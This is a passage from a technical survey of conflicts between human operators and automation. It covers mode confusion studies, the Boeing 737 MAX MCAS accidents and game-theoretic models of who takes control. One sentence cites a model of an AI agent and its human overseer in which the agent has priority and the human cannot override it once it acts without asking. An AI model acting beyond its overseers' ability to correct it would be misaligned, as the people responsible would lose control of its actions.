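3. The software sent the ground station a message that Ressac had reached alpha. The operators' procedure allowed for this message only during automatic flight, so on their side it was lost and the procedure stayed in phase 1.
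4. The rain stopped and the safety pilot gave control back. Ressac headed for beta. The operators expected it to make for alpha, took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic.

In the net, the operators' step from phase 1 to phase 2 needs the message and a token in the place "automatic flight" at the same time. The message came while that place was empty and would not come again, so the step could no longer occur. About a dozen other team members were watching the mission, and none interpreted the helicopter's behaviour correctly.

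The operators had not realized that the software had changed phase, and the software had no signal that a person was flying. A wire from the switch to the software could have prevented the surprise if the software had then ignored waypoints during manual flight. Giving the machine better information may therefore remedy a human misunderstanding.

### Three patterns of hidden change

Pizziol and colleagues group the poor designs described in earlier accident analyses into three patterns. In the table, S1 to S4 are autopilot settings.

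| Pattern | What happens | Actual state | State the pilot assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated behaviour | The autopilot changes from S1 to S2 without a command | S2 | S1 |
| Limits on operator authority | The pilot changes S1 to S2, and the autopilot changes it back | S1 | S2 |
| Side effect | The pilot changes S1 to S2, which also changes another setting from S3 to S4 | S2 and S4 | S2 and S3 |

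In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, automatic trim repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a pilot who reset a flight computer in the air to stop a series of false warnings. The reset also disengaged the autopilot, apparently as a side effect. The MD-88 case combines two of the patterns, because the autopilot started to level off by itself and the captain's change of climb rate then cancelled the levelling-off as a side effect.

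To test the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot with features from several existing ones and searched its Petri net for transitions that could become dead. They found three places where the autopilot's protection against excessive speed would cause a conflict:

- **Unwanted climb.** The aircraft is flying level and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed. The autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet a minute to slow it down.
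- **Disconnection.** The aircraft exceeds its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnects. The cockpit cannot sound two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm suppresses the one for disconnection.
- **Interrupted descent.** The aircraft nears its maximum speed while descending. The protection calls for a climb, but the target altitude is lower, so the autopilot resolves the inconsistency by levelling off.

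All three are examples of automated behaviour, so the experiment that followed did not test the other two patterns.

### Ten pilots in a simulator

Ten general aviation pilots took part, with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience. They knew they would face abnormal situations. A tutorial explained the autopilot, and each pilot had to recall its logic correctly at least twice. Then, in an hour of simulator training, they met all three situations, explained them and recovered from them. The test flight lasted 15 minutes.

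| Situation | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb, with traffic 600 feet above | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection just below a target of 11,000 feet | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Interrupted descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot foresaw the unwanted climb and slowed the aircraft in time. Eight of the other nine flew above their assigned altitude, towards the traffic, and all eight said afterwards that they had missed both the mode change and the altitude error. (The table counts one of them as having noticed because he or she reacted during the flight.) They had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control. The experimenters used a strict test, counting the conflict as unresolved once the aircraft was 100 feet too high, which takes six seconds at 1,000 feet a minute. But more time would not have helped pilots who didn't know anything was wrong.

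All the pilots noticed the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft approached 11,000 feet. They could fix the problem by pressing one button, but half took 18 seconds or more to do anything relevant, and three mishandled the situation. At its programmed 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would have taken 32 seconds after the disconnection to overshoot its target by 500 feet, the most permitted. One of the three pilots first acted after 37 seconds, but the other two acted within nine, so slowness alone does not explain the failures.

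In the interrupted descent, most pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what. Only one said he had understood it, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. Pizziol and colleagues suggest this situation was harder because it combined two hidden changes.

The results confirm that the transitions the net identified can cause real conflicts, even among pilots who have just practised them. The results do not explain well why some transitions were worse than others, because all the pilots met the situations in the same order, and the unwanted climb came during a busy phase of flight and the disconnection during a quiet one. The experiment also included no automatic mode change that the net classed as harmless, so it could not show how well the method separates dangerous changes from safe ones. Airline pilots, who have more experience with automation, might have done better.

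### Comparing the autopilot with a mental model

Rushby uses a different method, model checking, to look for the same kind of surprise. In model checking, a program explores every state that a system can reach. Rushby describes the autopilot as one set of states and the pilot's mental model of how it works as another. The program runs the two together and searches for a sequence of events after which they no longer match.

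For the MD-88, Rushby assumed a simple mental model in which the capture is either on or off. The pilot switches it with a button, and otherwise it goes off only when the aircraft reaches the target altitude. This model matches the autopilot if it has the capture on exactly when the autopilot has the capture armed or is levelling off. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a violation, through the same steps that had misled the captain: arming the capture, approaching the altitude and then selecting vertical speed.

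Leveson and Palmer had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude, and had checked this repair by hand. When Rushby made the change, the program found a new surprise, because pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture while the mental model left it on. After he corrected this, the program found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the capture button in that mode, after which the descriptions agreed in all seven reachable states.

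Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture is armed can change at any time, and added a light that shows its actual state. If the pilot checks the light before every action, no action has a surprising result. But the model treats checking the light and acting as a single step, so the mode cannot change in between. In the MD-88 simulator it changed in that interval, and with the original autopilot logic the light would not have helped the captain.

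Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, but Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough to find error-prone designs, even if it doesn't match any particular pilot's. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) suggest taking the model from training material, since a manual is meant to give pilots an adequate picture of the system.

The Petri net is based on the assumption that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and the meaning of every signal, and can go wrong only by missing a signal. The analyst therefore doesn't need a separate theory of what the pilot believes about that logic, but has to decide which signals pilots will miss. During the unwanted climb, the display showed the new vertical speed in red, and Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would not perceive it.

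Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names two main causes of surprise, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that they need different remedies. Rushby's method addresses inadequate mental models, and the Petri net addresses inadequate information. This may be why the net identified the interrupted descent as a conflict but did not indicate that pilots would notice the change and mistake it for a breakdown. The net also cannot predict how long a pilot will take to react, and Pizziol and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds every conflict.

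Later work extended the use of model checking. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined it with simulations of pilots and automation. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applied it to a written specification for a system with a driver. The analysis found 52 transitions with faults in how the system would communicate its state to the driver, and 23 where the specification allowed more than one behaviour.

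### Sharing the decision or informing the pilot

Pizziol and colleagues offered two remedies in 2012. One is to remove the hidden transition, so that the mode changes only by a shared decision. This would have suited the helicopter, whose software could have waited for the operators to confirm each new phase. It would suit the MD-88 less well, because an autopilot that needed permission to level off might overshoot its altitude whenever the crew were busy. It cannot prevent the disconnection, because no autopilot can fly an aircraft outside its speed limits, even if the crew withhold consent.

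The other remedy is to inform the pilot. In the net, a signal moves the pilot's token along with the autopilot's, but the pilot may miss or misread it. The 2014 version therefore allows the pilot's token, after an automatic change, to be in the new state, the old state, or a third state that the pilot has wrongly inferred.

Tessier and Dehais tested how much the form of the signal matters. Thirteen people took manual control of a ground robot to identify a target on a video display. A simulated battery failure then made the robot start back to base, and three indicators on the screen showed this. Nine of the thirteen did not see them and kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to leave. In a second experiment with eleven people, a message about the battery replaced the video for four seconds. Nine of the eleven handed control back immediately.

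The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. The message had cleared up their misunderstanding but not the conflict over what to do. Blanking the display is also drastic. A robot's operator can do without video for four seconds, but a pilot climbing towards other traffic might need the display that disappeared.

A message can also explain why the mode changed. For the interrupted descent, Pizziol and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a message saying that the aircraft levelled off because its speed was too high and the selected vertical speed was inconsistent. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays also show the conditions under which a system will change mode. Such a display might have warned the MD-88's captain that the levelling-off was about to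 start, whereas a notice of the change itself came too late.

Pizziol and colleagues also list recurrent training as an option. Their own experiment gives little reason to rely on it, because the pilots had rehearsed the same three situations shortly before failing to resolve most of them.

An aircraft might also be able to detect a misunderstanding as it happens. *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (Pizziol, 2013) develops a version of the net for this purpose that tracks several possible states of the pilot's knowledge. When the pilot appears to make an error, the method searches for an earlier signal that would make the action sensible if the pilot had missed it. The cockpit could then repeat that signal. The method assumes that missed signals are more common than slips of the hand.

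### Conflicts of autonomy

Drivers can conflict with automation even when they know which mode it is in. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* (Vanderhaegen, 2016) describes each party's autonomy, or ability to act alone, by its competence (what it can do), its availability (whether it is free to do it) and its prescription (what it is supposed to do). A conflict of autonomy occurs when the parties clash on any of these. Vanderhaegen models all three with Petri nets and applies them to a driver with automatic speed control.

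Vanderhaegen and Richard (2024), in *Multi-model based behaviour analysis for inclusive mobility*, turn this approach into a search procedure. They drew four nets for the normal behaviour of road users, one for a lane-keeping assistant and one for adaptive cruise control, which also manages the distance to the car in front. They then looked for transitions with the same label in different nets, which show where one event sets off two responses. For example, "trajectory deviation" is part of a driver's manoeuvre to avoid an obstacle, but it also makes the lane-keeping assistant steer back towards the obstacle.

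A shared trigger is not always a conflict, so Vanderhaegen and Richard compare the matches with fault trees, which are diagrams of how accidents and blockages happen. The procedure produced three risky scenarios, and everyone behaves normally in each. In one, the driver and the cruise control both correctly stop for a blocked roundabout, which leaves the car across a tramway. Because the method matches labels, it would miss a conflict if the analyst gave one event two names.

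Vanderhaegen (2021), in *Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control*, presented conflicts with lane keeping and cruise control to 43 experienced drivers for comment, and to 17 people in a tutorial. Their answers supported the method as a way to find possible conflicts, but the answers are not measurements of how people drive.

Aquaplaning, in which a car's tyres lose contact with a wet road, shows why informing the driver may not be enough. One way to regain control is to avoid both braking and accelerating. Cruise control may brake or accelerate to maintain its set speed, and drivers commonly switch it off by pressing the brake. Even a driver who understands all this has to find another way to switch it off while the car is sliding.

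## Pilots against automatic trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot who immediately notices that an automated system is pushing the aircraft the wrong way can still lose control of the aircraft if the system keeps adding to its input after the pilot has run out of strength. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both aircraft, a system called MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

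### Inputs that keep growing

A small change to the static example with two targets reproduces the core of this conflict. The operator's target is still +1, the controller's is −1, and the position is x = u₁ + u₂. But effort now costs nothing, and each party keeps adding input in proportion to its own remaining error:

du₁/dt = k(1 − x)

du₂/dt = −k(1 + x)

Adding the equations gives dx/dt = −2kx, so the position settles at 0. Subtracting them shows that the gap between the inputs grows at a constant rate of 2k. If both inputs start at zero, then u₁ = kt and u₂ = −kt. The inputs in the static example had an equilibrium at 9 and −9, but the inputs have none here, because at position 0 each party still has an error of one unit and keeps changing its input to remove it. The model has no delay, so this failure differs from the growing swings of the shared steering wheel.

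Pushing harder helps the operator only briefly. If the operator's gain is twice the controller's, the position settles at 1/3, nearer the operator's target, but both inputs grow a third faster than with equal gains.

In practice the growth ends when one party reaches a limit. Let k be 1 per second, and suppose the operator's input cannot exceed 5. For five seconds the machine does not move, so anyone watching only its position has no warning of what follows. Then the operator's input stops growing while the controller's continues, and the position moves towards −1, covering half the distance in 0.7 seconds and 95 per cent of it in three. An input of only −6 from the controller is enough to bring the position to −1.

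### The elevator, the stabiliser and MCAS

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, called the stabiliser, with a hinged flap along its rear edge, called the elevator. When the pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator rises, which pushes the tail down and brings the nose up. Holding the column back for long is tiring, so pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser until the aircraft keeps the attitude they want without force on the column. On a 737 they can do this with thumb switches, which run an electric motor, or by turning a large wheel by hand. Automatic systems use the same motor.

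The elevator's effect lasts only while the pilot keeps pulling, but the stabiliser stays where the motor leaves it. The stabiliser is also much larger, so a large enough tilt overpowers the elevator.

The 737 MAX has bigger engines than its predecessor, the 737NG, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is high. If this angle is too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this tendency by trimming the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

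Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, describe the original MCAS cycle. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second until it reached its target, which could be 2.5 degrees away and take about nine seconds to reach. It then paused for five seconds and started again if the sensor reading was still too high, with no limit on the number of repetitions. The cycle would have ended when the nose came down if the sensor had been working, but with a sensor that read far too high, it could continue however low the nose was.

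### Two flights

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, a recent replacement, read 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew stopped the automatic trim with the cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric motor, and landed safely. Their captain did not report the nose-down trimming or the use of the switches, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

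On Flight 610 the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and ran for most of the flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim. The captain countered it with the thumb switches and lowered the flaps again. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS would not have activated again if the flaps had stayed down, but the crew raised them.

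The captain then countered 21 activations, each time bringing the stabiliser back to about where it had been. He never mentioned this to the first officer, who may not have known when he took over the controls. The table shows what happened next. The stabiliser setting was 5.4 units at the start, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim before the next activation | Lowest recorded setting | Pull on the column |
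|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | – |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |

The captain had used the thumb switches to undo each movement of the stabiliser, so no opposing inputs built up. The first officer trimmed less and pulled back more on the control column, so nose-up elevator accumulated against nose-down stabiliser, much as u₁ and u₂ do in the abstract model, until pulling could no longer hold the nose up.

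Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence:

1. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right never exceeded about 15.
2. When the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain was by then pulling with a force of about 41 kilograms.
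3. The captain trimmed up for two seconds. Five seconds later MCAS started again, and the captain interrupted it with a longer input.
4. The crew switched off the electric trim with the stabiliser at 2.3 units. A third activation had no effect.
5. For two and a half minutes they pulled with an average force of 43 kilograms. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said that it was not working.
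6. They reconnected the motor and trimmed up twice, briefly. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1.0. The recording ended 23 seconds after this last activation began.

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' thumb switches for electric trim while the stabiliser was still badly out of trim. The pilots could not restore their electric trim without also re-enabling MCAS.

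Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The Ethiopian bureau lists earlier electrical and flight-control faults that a bird strike could not explain. Either way, MCAS received the same false reading. The NTSB also notes that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. The Lion Air crew's manuals and training had not mentioned it.

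Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing assumed that pilots could counter MCAS's automatic trim with the elevator alone. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, rejected that assumption for cases where MCAS activated repeatedly. They also found that Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment had never let MCAS move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. If a pilot stops the trim motor after three seconds, the stabiliser moves only about 0.8 degrees.

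### A column movement with two possible results

Barshi, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and colleagues looked for the source of the pilots' confusion by comparing the trim system with the pilot's mental model of it and with the information the cockpit provides. Rushby had made the first of these comparisons for the MD-88. Barshi and colleagues drew the system as a diagram of its states and the events that move it between them.

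On the 737NG, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the trim motor when the pilot moves the column in the direction opposite to the trim. Boeing disabled this switch during nose-down trimming by MCAS, because MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back. In the diagram for the MAX, the arrow for pulling back during MCAS trimming therefore leads from "motor engaged" back to the same state instead of to "motor disengaged".

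A pilot who pulled back on the control column against nose-down trim would stop the trim motor if the autopilot was running it, but not if MCAS was. No display showed which system was trimming, so although the designer could fully predict the behaviour, to the pilot the same movement had two possible results. The problem resembles a hidden mode change, and Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent mode indication or better pilot education as possible remedies.

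Pushing forward always stopped nose-up trim, whichever system commanded it, but pulling back only sometimes stopped nose-down trim. Barshi and colleagues argue that this asymmetry would confuse pilots even if an indicator showed MCAS at work. They also find that as activations accumulate, the aircraft crosses a boundary beyond which the pilot is not strong enough to hold the nose up, and nothing in the cockpit marks the crossing. This boundary corresponds to the limit in the abstract model.

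Their diagrams also show that the 737NG has one cut-out switch for the automatic trim and another for the pilots' electric trim, so a crew can disconnect the automation and keep using the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch disconnects both. With the older arrangement, the Ethiopian crew could presumably have stopped MCAS without losing their own electric trim.

The analysis came after the accidents, when it was clear which part of the aircraft to examine, and it assumes that MAX pilots would expect the trim to work as it did on the 737NG. It convincingly explains why the column misled pilots. But a state diagram doesn't include forces or reaction times, so it cannot show how quickly a pilot had to act.

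### A deadline for the pilot

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, estimated this with a simulated 737 MAX. For short periods, they describe the aircraft's pitching motion by an equation of the same form as the basic model,

dx/dt = Ax + Bδ

where x holds the vertical speed and the rate at which the nose is pitching, and δ is the elevator angle. They ran their tests in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, to which they added a scripted pilot, a reconstruction of MCAS and three kinds of sensor error. If s(t) is the true angle of attack, the faulty readings are:

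- **Sudden error:** the sensor sticks at a fixed value δ, as Curran and colleagues assume for the Ethiopian aircraft. (This δ is a sensor reading and has nothing to do with the elevator.)
- **Delta error:** the reading is s(t) + δ, a constant offset, as on the Lion Air aircraft.
- **Gradual error:** the reading is s(t₀) + f(t), which starts at the true value at time t₀ and drifts away from it.

Curran and colleagues put the angle-of-attack threshold for MCAS at about 17 degrees. A sensor stuck above that threshold keeps MCAS active whatever the aircraft does. With the 21-degree offset on the Lion Air aircraft, the reading would have dropped below the threshold only if the true angle fell below about −4 degrees.

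The pilot needs time to notice the problem and time to undo it. If the stabiliser is d degrees out of place and the pilot turns the trim wheel r times per second, the total is

τ = reaction time + 18d/r

because it takes 18 turns of the wheel to move a 737's stabiliser by one degree. The pilot must finish before the aircraft reaches the ground, and also before the next activation, which the model puts 11 seconds after the last. Undoing a full activation takes 18 × 2.5 = 45 turns. To cancel repeated activations, the pilot therefore has to average

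45 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1 turns per second

for as long as the fault lasts, which Curran and colleagues consider physically impractical. Their scripted pilot manages 3.5 turns per second and usually takes five seconds to react. Such a pilot has undone only 21 of the 45 turns when the next activation begins. One missed deadline is not fatal, but the unfinished turns carry over.

The result is sensitive to the length of the cycle. At the rate that Barshi and colleagues give, a full activation takes 9.3 seconds and the pause lasts another five, so a pilot would need to make about 3.1 turns per second, which is still hard work but possible for the scripted pilot.

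A more basic objection is that pilots had little reason to turn the wheel against the motor. While the electric motor is connected, they can use the thumb switches, as the Lion Air captain did. Once they disconnect it, MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser, and they need the wheel only to undo the movement that has already occurred. The figure of 4.1 fairly compares the motor with a human arm, but it does not describe what either crew had to do.

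### The stress tests

In the main tests, a sensor fault began 100 seconds into the simulation and lasted 50 seconds. Curran and colleagues varied one quantity at a time to find the point at which the aircraft could no longer be saved. They compared the original MCAS, Boeing's redesign and an arbiter of their own.

The redesigned system compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the elevator. In the abstract model, this gives the controller a lower limit than the operator.

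| Test | Original MCAS | Redesign | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor, lowest reading that caused a loss | 17° | No loss | No loss |
| Offset sensor, smallest offset that caused a loss | 13.9° | No loss | No loss |
| Fault of 18°, shortest duration that caused a loss | 40.5 s | No loss | No loss |
| Fault of 18°, time the pilot had to react | 2.8 s | No loss | No loss |
| Steadily drifting sensor, slowest drift that caused a loss | 1.5° per second | No loss | No loss |
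| Stall caused by the pilot, lowest pitch that caused a loss | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Stall caused by the pilot at 50° pitch, time the pilot had to react | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

With the original system, any stuck or offset reading large enough to trigger MCAS for the full 50 seconds led to a crash if the pilot took five seconds to react. The aircraft became unrecoverable after the third activation. To survive, the pilot had to react within 2.8 seconds. The safety assessment allowed three seconds for an undistracted pilot, and Curran and colleagues cite a Federal Aviation Administration handbook that treats four seconds as common. Both crews that crashed were distracted by a stick shaker and conflicting instruments.

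Even so, the 2.8 seconds depends on the scripted pilot as much as on the aircraft. The scripted pilot pulls the column with a fixed input and turns the wheel by hand. If the fault lasts long enough, this pilot cannot save the aircraft, however quickly he reacts. The real Lion Air captain faced a fault that never stopped and, by Curran and colleagues' own account, held his altitude at about 5,250 feet for some seven minutes.

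Curran and colleagues checked the simulator against that flight, and the simulated path closely followed the recorded one when they imitated the crew's responses, although they used an offset of 15 degrees instead of 21. The match supports the flight model, but it is weak evidence for the reaction limits, which come from a pilot who behaves differently. They also had no access to Boeing's software and rebuilt both versions of MCAS from public documents, so they report their results to much greater precision than the evidence justifies.

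The redesign's perfect score on sensor faults was expected, because its tests only ever made one of the two sensors faulty, and the redesign checks whether the sensors disagree. The check would miss a fault that made both sensors wrong by a similar amount, which the same weather could cause. MCAS could then activate wrongly, but only once, and the pilot could counter it.

The original system did better in the tests of pilot-caused stalls because it kept trimming the nose down until the stall was over. The redesign gives the pilot 1.7 seconds less to begin the recovery, but this disadvantage appears in extreme conditions. In these tests, the pilot raises the nose to between 46 and 52 degrees, whereas the Ethiopian aircraft was climbing at a pitch of about 15 degrees just after take-off.

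Sources also disagree about whether MCAS was intended for stall recovery. Curran and colleagues describe it as a system to prevent stalls. According to Barshi and colleagues, Boeing designed it to make the MAX's column forces and pitching behaviour resemble those of the 737NG. If Barshi and colleagues are right, the redesign removed a benefit that MCAS was never meant to provide.

### Fixed priority or an arbiter

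Curran and colleagues argue that the original MCAS always gave priority to the automation, that the redesign always gives it to the pilot, and that either rule fails when the side with priority is wrong. They propose using the evidence in each case to decide which side should have priority.

Their arbiter estimates the angle of attack in two ways, from the aircraft's motion through the air and from a flight model that uses lift, speed and altitude. If the estimates agree, it compares each sensor's reading with them and rejects any that is too far off. If an accepted reading indicates a stall, MCAS acts, repeatedly if necessary. If no reading passes, MCAS does nothing and the pilot flies alone. As the table shows, the arbiter matched the better of Boeing's two designs in every test.

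Curran and colleagues present the arbiter as a way of choosing whether to trust the pilot or the automation, but the arbiter checks only whether there is credible evidence of a stall, not what the pilot is doing. This suits the two accidents, where the evidence was false. It could be less useful to a pilot flying close to a stall for a good reason that the sensors do not detect.

They also claim that multiple independent estimates prevent two matching faulty sensors from ever misleading the arbiter. This claim is too strong, because both estimates use data from the same pair of air-data units. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the false angle of attack also distorted the airspeed and altitude on the left side. Errors that spread this way could make two estimates agree on a wrong answer. If the arbiter accepted that answer, the system would trim the aircraft repeatedly, as the original MCAS did.

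In the original design, the automation did not have quite the absolute priority that Curran and colleagues describe. They write that the design had no cut-out switch, but the crews of the earlier Lion Air flight and the Ethiopian flight both used one. The thumb switches also interrupted MCAS while the pilot pressed them, and MCAS resumed five seconds after the pilot let go. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, each party could pre-empt the other, and neither had a control guarantee.

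Guaranteeing pilots the last word makes sense because they can look out of the window, compare instruments and notice when a warning makes no sense, and because a fixed rule is easy to learn and predict. Boeing also had a reputation for giving pilots that authority, so its admirers might feel personally injured by MCAS, as the pilot Albright writes. The argument for an arbiter is that pilots sometimes stall sound aircraft and that people under stress react late.

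Which arrangement is safer depends on how often each kind of error occurs. An arbiter is safer than pilot priority only if it rescues more aircraft from pilots' mistakes than it endangers by wrongly favoring the automation. The stress tests show how severe an error each design can survive, but not how often such errors occur. Two fatal crashes within five months involved sensor faults on this aircraft. Curran and colleagues offer no comparable record of crashes that repeated trimming would have prevented.

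The two positions are closer than they look. In the journal version of the study, Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) propose that pilots should be able to disable the arbiter if its algorithm goes wrong, and that it should first go through hundreds of hours of simulated flight with real pilots. The arbiter would then settle disputes from moment to moment, but the pilot could still end them. That ability would be of little use unless the controls left to the pilot after switching off the automation worked at the aircraft's current speed. The Ethiopian crew could switch off the automatic trim, but that left them with a hand wheel they could not use.

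## Games over who takes and keeps control

On the 737 MAX, the pilot and MCAS kept taking control of the trim motor from each other, so their inputs alternated instead of adding up. Since 2022, a family of models has treated this kind of conflict as a game over who has control. Only one party steers at a time, and each must decide when the benefit of trying to take control outweighs the penalty for doing so.

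### One claim under two tie rules

Suppose the automation starts in control. Each party can claim control, which adds 2 to its loss, or do nothing. A party that claims alone gets control, and if neither claims, the automation keeps it. The operator loses 1 if she ends up in control and 4 otherwise. The automation loses 1 if it ends up in control and 5 otherwise. The designer must decide who gets control if both claim it. Each cell of the table gives the operator's total loss, then the automation's.

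| Who claims | Operator wins ties | Automation wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Only the operator | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Only the automation | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Both | 3, 7 | 6, 3 |

If the operator wins ties, claiming control always gives it to her, at a total cost of 3 instead of 4, so she claims it whatever the automation does. A counterclaim would only raise the automation's cost from 5 to 7, so the automation yields, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

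If the automation wins ties, no pair of choices is stable. When the automation does nothing, the operator does better to claim control, but the automation then does better to block her by claiming it too. Her claim is now wasted, so she does better to stop. The automation then has no reason to claim control, and the cycle starts again.

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each party chooses at random whether to claim control, with a probability that makes the other's expected loss the same whether it claims or does nothing. If the operator claims with probability q, the automation's expected loss is 1 + 4q from doing nothing and 3 from claiming, so q is 1/2. If the automation claims with probability r, the operator's expected loss is 3 + 3r from claiming and 4 from doing nothing, so r is 1/3.

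The operator's expected cost is then 4 and the automation's is 3. If she had no means of claiming control, her expected cost would still be 4, but the automation's would be 1. Without priority, her right to claim control therefore raises the automation's expected cost by 2 without lowering her own.

Higher stakes for the operator make this worse. Suppose she now loses 10 instead of 4 if the automation stays in control. With priority, she claims control as before. Without it, she still claims with probability 1/2, because that probability depends only on the automation's payoffs, but the automation's probability of claiming rises to 7/9. Her chance of getting control therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9. This result assumes that the automation has information about her stakes and plays strategically.

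Giving the operator priority removes the automation's reason to contest her claim. But it is not enough to protect an operator who already holds control, because the automation can take it whenever she does nothing. With the original costs, she would have to defend her control with probability 1/2, while the automation claimed it with probability 2/3. A designer can remove both parties' reason to claim control by letting the automation take it only with her consent, which gives her what Tessier and Dehais call a control guarantee.

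Giving the operator priority does not minimise the combined cost. In the example, the two costs add up to 8 when she has priority, 7 on average when the automation wins ties, and 5 if neither claims control. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a model of an AI agent and its human overseer, instead gives the agent priority, so the human cannot override it once it chooses to act without asking.

### A contest with an intruder

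*FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) extends this kind of decision to a machine that moves over many time steps. The variable α is 0 when a defender holds control and 1 when an adversary does. At each step, the machine's state x changes according to the holder's steering rule, and either side may claim control, at a cost of d(x) for the defender or a(x) for the adversary. If both claim control, the holder keeps it. The defender tries to minimise the total cost and the adversary to maximise it.

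The value of control depends on the machine's physical state. Let G be the defender's expected future cost if the adversary has control next, minus the defender's expected future cost if the defender has it. With quadratic costs, G is usually larger when the machine is far from its target. Banik and Bopardikar (2023) give the full equilibrium conditions in *FlipDyn with Control*, where both sides also choose how to steer the machine.

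| Value of control, G | Defender holds control | Adversary holds control |
|---|---|---|
| No more than either claim cost | Neither claims | Neither claims |
| More than a, but not more than d | Adversary takes control unopposed | Neither claims |
| More than d, but not more than a | Neither claims | Defender takes control unopposed |
| More than both | Defender claims with probability 1 − a/G, adversary with d/G | Defender claims with probability a/G, adversary with 1 − d/G |

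The last cell of the table reproduces the one-step example if each party has its own G. Control is worth 4 to the automation and 3 to the operator, so the operator claims control with probability 2/4 = 1/2 and the automation with probability 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

For a linear machine with one state variable, x, G and both claim costs are proportional to x². The x² cancels, so the probabilities do not depend on how far the machine is from its target. Banik and Bopardikar computed two such cases over 50 steps, with an adversary who applies no steering after taking control.

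In one case, the uncontrolled machine drifts 1 per cent closer to its target at each step. The value of control, G, levels off as the players look further ahead, and both sides settle into steady claim probabilities. In the other case, the uncontrolled machine moves 10 per cent further away at each step, so G grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. While the defender holds control, its probability of claiming, 1 − a/G, then approaches 1, and the adversary's probability of attacking, d/G, approaches 0. The defender keeps control but has to claim it at nearly every step.

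This game suits the case Banik and Bopardikar have in mind, in which an intruder hijacks a machine's control signals and tries to drive it as far off course as possible. It is a poor model of a driving assistant because it is zero-sum, and tiring the driver does not help a lane-keeping system. Random choices also make sense for an intruder, who benefits from being unpredictable, but an operator could hardly work with an assistant that released the controls at random.

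### Sharing an objective

*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) replaces the intruder with an assistant. The operator and the automation now minimise the same total cost, which includes *h* each time the operator acts to change who has control and *a* each time the automation does. The rules favour the operator. When she has control, it passes to the automation only if both act. When the automation has control and asks her to take over, she always gets control if she acts. If she acts unasked, she gets it with probability *p*, which represents her uncertain intent.

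Let G now be the expected future cost with the automation in control minus the expected future cost with the operator in control. If the operator is in control, the two hand over to the automation only when G ≤ −(h + a), so that the saving is at least as large as both charges combined.

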